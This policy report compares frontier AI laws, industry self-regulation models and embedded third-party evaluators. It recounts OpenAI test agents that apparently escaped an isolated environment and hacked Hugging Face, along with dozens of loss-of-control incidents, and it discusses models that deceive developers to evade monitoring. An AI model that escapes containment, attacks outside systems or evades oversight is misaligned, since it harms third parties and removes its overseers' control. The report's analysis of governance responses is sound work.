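| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale by the first date have until 2 August 2027 |

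The thresholds count the computing operations used to train a model, and the EU's is a tenth of California's. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and more risks than any US state law, as well as a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

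New York and California both softened their laws before they were final. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. California's legislature had also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

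New York's new office can write additional rules without waiting for the legislature, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and in this respect the state went further than California. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will be part of the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and that this agency will also receive developers' incident reports.

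### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists ten things the framework must describe. They include how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

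However, a company that breaks its framework now also breaks state law. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance too, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The invented developer that skipped its hacking test would probably have committed two violations, one by skipping the test and one by writing that it had "followed its framework". It could have to pay up to $2 million.

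SB 53 would also protect some of the fifteen employees who knew about the test if they spoke up. It forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General. If such an employee is fired, for example, and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

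SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a test it had promised, release the model a week later, and announce the change three weeks after that.

SB 53 resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but without the government's checks. Nobody approves a developer's framework, and the law gives no state office the power to inspect a developer or order a test.

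OpenAI has already been accused of violating SB 53. In May 2026 it published a framework for the law that promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any of these ratings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The most recent was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

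OpenAI may have rated the models without publishing the results. That might not satisfy SB 53, which requires the report on each new model to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. The Midas Project could compare a legally binding document with three published reports, so its accusation is much more specific than most criticism of voluntary promises. But only the Attorney General can take OpenAI to court for the penalties. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's main limitation when he said of the companies, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

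### The EU's rules and its code of practice

The EU AI Act leaves companies less choice because it sets the duties itself, so a developer can't escape them by editing its safety framework. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

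The Act describes the duties in fairly general terms. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused. Until formal European standards are ready, a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

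Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself. But a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest defence, and the Commission can find that it has broken the Act. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

The code is stricter than SB 53 about some incidents. Its deadlines depend on how serious the incident is, and a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody has died or been injured. It is less clear whether this covers an experimental model that the company hasn't yet offered in the EU.

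The Commission also has more ways to act than California does under SB 53. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company that refuses to provide information. These powers are close to the enforcement pyramid, with several steps between a request and a ban.

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and before imposing a fine it has to give the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. A completed case by early December would have been very quick. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. In two years, a developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the one under investigation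 several times.

### China's rules

China regulates AI services more than model development. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules cover training data, privacy and discrimination, and forbid content that endangers state power or national unity. Officials can order a provider to correct a fault or suspend the service.

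Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for closer monitoring of AI risks. The Interim Measures give the government more control before a launch than any American state has, but they don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A model that escaped during internal testing could therefore do a lot of damage before the measures applied to it.

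### How much would a fine hurt?

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the quarter before it listed on the stock market. At that rate, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum equals less than half an hour.

A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company. Three per cent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' worth. A developer earning $17 billion a quarter would have annual revenue of $68 billion, so the EU could fine it up to about $2 billion, some 2,000 times the California maximum. The limit would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year.

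The difference matters in the earlier example, where delaying a release would cost a developer $500 million and save it an expected $100 million. Releasing at once would leave it $400 million better off. Suppose the early release also broke the developer's safety framework. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A $2 billion fine would make the developer wait if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 20%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, though, so in practice the chance of being caught would have to be higher.

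A court ruling under SB 53 that a developer had lied about its safety tests would probably still alarm business customers and investors, and it might help shareholders suing over the same statement. As with corporate fraud, the damage to the developer's reputation could cost it more than the fine, though customers might care less about a missed test that never affected them.

It's also unclear how courts would count violations, since SB 53 doesn't specify. If every misleading statement to every customer counted separately, even a small maximum fine per violation could add up to a large sum. A developer's lawyers would presumably argue that one skipped test is one violation.

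### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. Many people had expected the law to cover this kind of accident.

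California's SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting incidents. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

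The state then turned to other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main accusations against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control, while it removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies and missed several weeks of signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The second is that testing dangerous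 models in this way is a public nuisance because it threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), again raised the problem of negative externalities by arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also wants repayment for people and organisations that lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

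Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even an official with legal power to demand documents could not get a full account in the roughly two months before he sued. He did learn that there had been more than 80 incidents, which no customer or journalist had been able to make the company disclose.

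OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and continued to cooperate with the Attorney General. Other developers had similar incidents, which supports part of this reply, but a company can be legally responsible for a dangerous practice even if its rivals do the same.

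The complaint's title page cites only the two older laws, so Bonta doesn't appear to be seeking SB 53's own penalties. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 allows this by leaving existing remedies in place.

There are good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines but not for a court order that would change how a company tests its models. Fines for unfair competition are up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Three paint companies that had promoted lead paint in California agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after losing a public nuisance case.

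Those cases involved products that companies had sold to the public for many years. Bonta has to persuade a court that internal experiments threaten the public as a whole, and that OpenAI's statements about them were likely to mislead people. OpenAI could argue that any harm to Hugging Face is a matter between two companies. A court will probably take years to decide these questions, unless OpenAI settles first. In early December, Bonta's claims were still only allegations.

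The private class action that OpenAI faced in September can't collect penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can. The plaintiffs have to rely on other law and will generally need to show that a breach harmed them personally. A private suit could compensate victims, unlike a fine paid to the state, but it is much less useful for a near miss that injured nobody.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states asking OpenAI to explain the breach. At least eight states had already sued the company, saying its chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Those suits mostly concern people who used the product, whereas California's would protect people who may never have used it.

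Suits like these require officials who understand the technology. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has been building that expertise in his office. Without it, a regulator that wins access to a developer's files may not know which ones matter.

### Proposals for stronger laws

The Hugging Face incident quickly changed demands for regulation. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed laws that create a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

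The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents.

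None of this is law yet, but it would remove the main weakness of SB 53, since companies would no longer choose all of their own standards. It also revives the idea of a power to shut down models. A CSIS study of developments up to June found that this idea had lost support after SB 1047 failed, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. The July incident happened a few weeks later.

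Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. All of them would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of companies before anything goes wrong:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
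- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a developer get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that one Republican supports, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

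The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to correcting the incentive in the example of the delayed release. If the developer had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own, it would choose to wait. This works only if the developer has enough money or insurance to pay. The developer would probably not be liable if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

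Schiff's approval requirement can work even when the developer doesn't have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, but only if officials judge a model correctly before release. The July incident involved experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released. Evaluators inside the company would probably help more with accidents of that kind.

### Do statutes go out of date too quickly?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is partly an attempt to get that evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state then uses incident reports and other information to decide what to require next.

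SB 53 also includes some measures to keep it from becoming outdated. Companies must review their frameworks every year, and from January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. But the legislature would have to pass any amendment, so an agency that can write rules, like New York's new office, should be able to respond faster.

The main reason SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, seven months after the law took effect, seems to have been political, so the hack is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. The law lists AI hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned legislators, so they had foreseen this kind of accident but set a very high threshold for reporting one. A law with a lower threshold could have covered the hack even without being updated.

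The public nuisance provision that Bonta is using dates from 1872. Broad laws can last a very long time because courts apply them to new facts, but companies can't easily tell in advance what such laws forbid, and a court may take several years to decide. A specific rule, such as a duty to report every unauthorised break-in by a model within five days, is easier to follow but more likely to need revision. It seems reasonable to have both.

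### Will companies face fifty different laws?

President Trump's December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", to avoid "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The worry is fair because a developer releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country, and lawyers could spend their time reconciling forms that don't improve safety.

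So far the main state laws have become more alike. New York adopted California's revenue threshold and many of its definitions. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and it stops cities and counties from passing their own rules on the same risks. Developers still have different deadlines for reporting most incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can surely meet the shorter one in both states. Illinois also requires outside evaluations, which the other two states leave optional.

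New York reached this agreement partly by cutting its penalties by 90%. If states copy each other's weakest provisions, the country could end up with consistent laws that achieve little.

A strong federal law would be the simplest solution, but overriding state laws before Congress passes one would leave most of these duties with no legal force. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a similar attempt by the Federal Communications Commission (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The three proposals in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, so they would set a national minimum without fully removing the differences between states. Those differences are a drawback, but keeping those laws also means that a weak federal regulator couldn't stop California from acting.

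### Would regulation help foreign rivals?

The Trump administration's main argument against strict rules is that they could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. If American developers had to wait for approval while Chinese ones did not, the most capable models might eventually come from companies that American law can't easily reach. Delay would then lead to some loss of safety as well as sales.

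The laws now in force give this argument little support. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow documents that the leading developers were already producing, and it exempts smaller companies from its main duties. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI made striking advances in the year after the law passed. Nobody knows what would have happened without the law, so it may have slowed progress, but any effect was too small to be obvious. Chinese developers also need permission to launch many public services at home, so American companies aren't competing with an unregulated industry.

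The argument is much stronger against the new proposals. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be meant to slow development, and a rival that ignored it could gain a large advantage. Supporters can reply that losing control of a self-improving system would be a disaster whichever country built it, and that a race makes losing control more likely. Whether a limit in one country would reduce the danger depends on how far ahead its developers are and whether other countries would follow. In early 2026 the best American and Chinese models were only a few per cent apart on some measures, so the leading country may have little time before the other catches up.

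An agreement between the two governments would avoid much of this problem. Forlini reported that on 14 September Altman called for federal regulation and for government help coordinating a treaty with China to slow AI development. California can't negotiate that treaty, though it can fine or sue OpenAI.

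## Can industry bodies and outside auditors make self-governance binding?

While they wait for a treaty or a federal law, developers could bind themselves more tightly than they have so far by setting up an industry body that punishes members for breaking its rules, or by letting outsiders inspect them and publish the findings. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers have tried similar arrangements, with very different results.

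### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged trust in the whole chemical industry. At the end of the decade, the industry's US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But the association required no outside checks, and it had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

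In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires each year. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average to begin with and then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

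Members' emissions fell because the whole industry was getting cleaner, so the association could truthfully advertise progress that its programme hadn't caused. The effect of the White House accord of September 2026 will be similarly hard to judge, because few comparable American developers stayed out of it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, an even worse result. But in a separate study they found that membership reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behaved the same way, a weak industry body might help them protect their model weights from thieves but do little about cyberattacks on hospitals.

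### Why nuclear operators listened to each other

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk.

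INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, some on loan from other utilities, to watch each plant at work for about two weeks and then grades the plant. The grades aren't public, but INPO has announced them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

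Peer pressure had limits even here. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that the senior managers were to blame, and the chief executive and the president soon left. The directors may have found INPO's criticism more persuasive once the regulator had closed their plant.

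American reactors ran much more reliably by the end of the 1980s. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, because the government regulator was also tightening its rules and every operator was an INPO member, which left no outside group for comparison.

### FINRA and the power to expel

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded mainly by fees from its members, oversees American stockbrokers. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose inspections impressed Ayres and Braithwaite, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels usually has to close.

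The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court. FINRA therefore doesn't have to rely on peer pressure among brokers.

FINRA has still missed serious misconduct. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that could inspect only released models could similarly miss problems with experimental ones.

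Courts also limit what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. An American AI body that blocked releases on its own authority could expect a similar challenge.

### Could an AI body work the same way?

AI developers share some of each other's risks. After the Hugging Face hack, California's governor proposed stricter standards for every AI company, not only OpenAI. But AI developers also compete for the same customers, and one company's accident may help another's sales. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could teach each other about safety without losing customers.

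Competition makes peer inspection harder too. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk wants leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise, but they would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate faults, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Close inspection could also reveal trade secrets.

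Developers also have little to lose by leaving an industry body. A company that quit the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models. To have anything like FINRA's power, an AI body would need to control something developers can't do without, such as a licence, insurance or computing power. Cloud companies could refuse to serve non-members, but some of the largest are developers themselves, and a joint refusal by competitors might break antitrust law.

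FINRA and INPO were also each backed by a strong regulator, which frontier AI lacks in the United States. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that governance has often worked best when it combined legal oversight, industry expertise and independent checks. The organization runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in the answer, but INPO and FINRA did combine all three. Responsible Care had industry expertise but no independent checks.

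### What five companies propose

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single American-led body to set standards, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They disagreed about how much power the government should have. In September, CNN reported that their companies were discussing an industry body, an idea from an essay in which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed something like FINRA.

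*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies. The table draws on the paper's summary chart, and "open" marks a point the chart doesn't settle. The court appeals follow from general US law, which lets companies challenge most final decisions by federal agencies.

| | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Who can appeal |
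|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, with a global body to coordinate pauses | Open | The agency, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | The developer, in court |
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal testing centre, alongside state laws | Open | Open | Open |
| Google | A new Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), under government supervision | The industry | Nobody at their own discretion; the developer certifies its model to FARO | Companies under audit get three procedural protections |
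| Microsoft (2023) | A new licensing regulator | Open | The regulator, by refusing a licence | The developer, in court |
| Meta | No outside body | Meta would lend the government technical staff | Only the developer | There would be no decision to appeal |

A hospital that thought officials had wrongly approved a model would find it harder to appeal than a developer would. US courts generally require claimants to show a concrete injury of their own, and the hospital might not have one before the model is released.

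In the invented case, the agency Anthropic proposes could block the model's release until the developer ran the missing hacking test. The regulator Microsoft proposed in 2023 could do the same, and it would also license the data centres that train models, which could catch problems earlier. That plan may no longer reflect everything Microsoft wants. OpenAI's plan would expand CAISI into the government's main testing body but doesn't settle whether it could halt a release, so CAISI might discover the skipped test and be unable to require it.

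Google's plan looks most like FINRA, but it leaves out much of what makes FINRA strong. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, the developer would certify it to FARO. Established audit firms would then check each company once a year, starting with whether it had followed its own process. The audit should catch the skipped test, but perhaps eleven months after the release, and a company whose process never included the test would pass.

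Meta rejects pre-release review. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Instead, he offers to give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials could then learn about dangers earlier than they would by testing finished models. But Meta would decide what to do about anything they found, and its statement doesn't mention outside audits.

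### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

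The researchers ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, even though the limits stayed the same.

The Gujarat result supports Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors to companies at random, and counts against letting developers pick their own auditors. But AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution audits. While a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, few people have the skills or access to reassess whether a model might deceive its developer.

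### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to get access to models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it. Risk also depends on how a company monitors and controls its models, which an outsider can't learn from the model alone.

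The evaluation terms were also tighter in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms:

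- Six METR employees get desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can redact sensitive information that falls into categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

METR can also say publicly whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

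METR published its first major assessment under such terms on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take the main conclusion largely on trust.

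The assessment had other weaknesses, all of which METR disclosed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

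METR was still willing to disagree with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a criticism few outsiders could have known enough to make.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners also keep most of what they learn confidential, but they report in full to an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't decide what the agency reads. METR has no such agency to report to, so Anthropic's redactions keep the evidence from everyone who might act on it.

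A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November, and the company refused on 4 December. In Anthropic's letter, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, but called the missing information highly commercially sensitive. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish the information isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. Anthropic's first letter doesn't address that argument.

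### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but it matters more if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

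These embedded assessments are fairly narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

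That right soon proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Without that right, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report for reassurance.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Both points seem right. Even these pilots improve on the terms METR accepted in June.

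### What happens if the company ends the arrangement?

A developer that dismissed its embedded evaluators would face only minor consequences. It would attract bad press, and the evaluators could presumably say that they had left. If it had promised embedded evaluators in its safety framework, it could be in breach of California's SB 53, but it could change the framework first. Illinois law might still require an outside evaluation, but the developer could presumably look for a friendlier evaluator. OpenAI could just let its pilots expire.

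Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

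METR published its disagreement with Anthropic after Gyges wrote in September, which suggests that close ties haven't stopped METR from criticising the company. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator might therefore withhold some criticisms, and readers would have no way to see them.

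Embedded evaluators also can't make a company fix what they find. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need things such as measurement standards, ways to report failures outside the company, and a duty on the company to correct them. A law could supply most of these and guarantee access, so that a company couldn't dismiss its evaluators, just as a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

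### Why developers ask for rules

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of a model. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

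A small change to the earlier example shows why a profit-seeking developer might ask a government to restrict it, which companies rarely do. Suppose two similar developers are each deciding whether to delay a release for safety. A developer that waits alone loses $500 million in sales, $450 million of which goes to its rival. As before, waiting also saves it an expected $100 million in accident costs. The table shows the developer's result compared with both companies releasing without delay.

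| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | Gains $50 million | Loses $400 million |
| The developer releases | Gains $450 million | No change |

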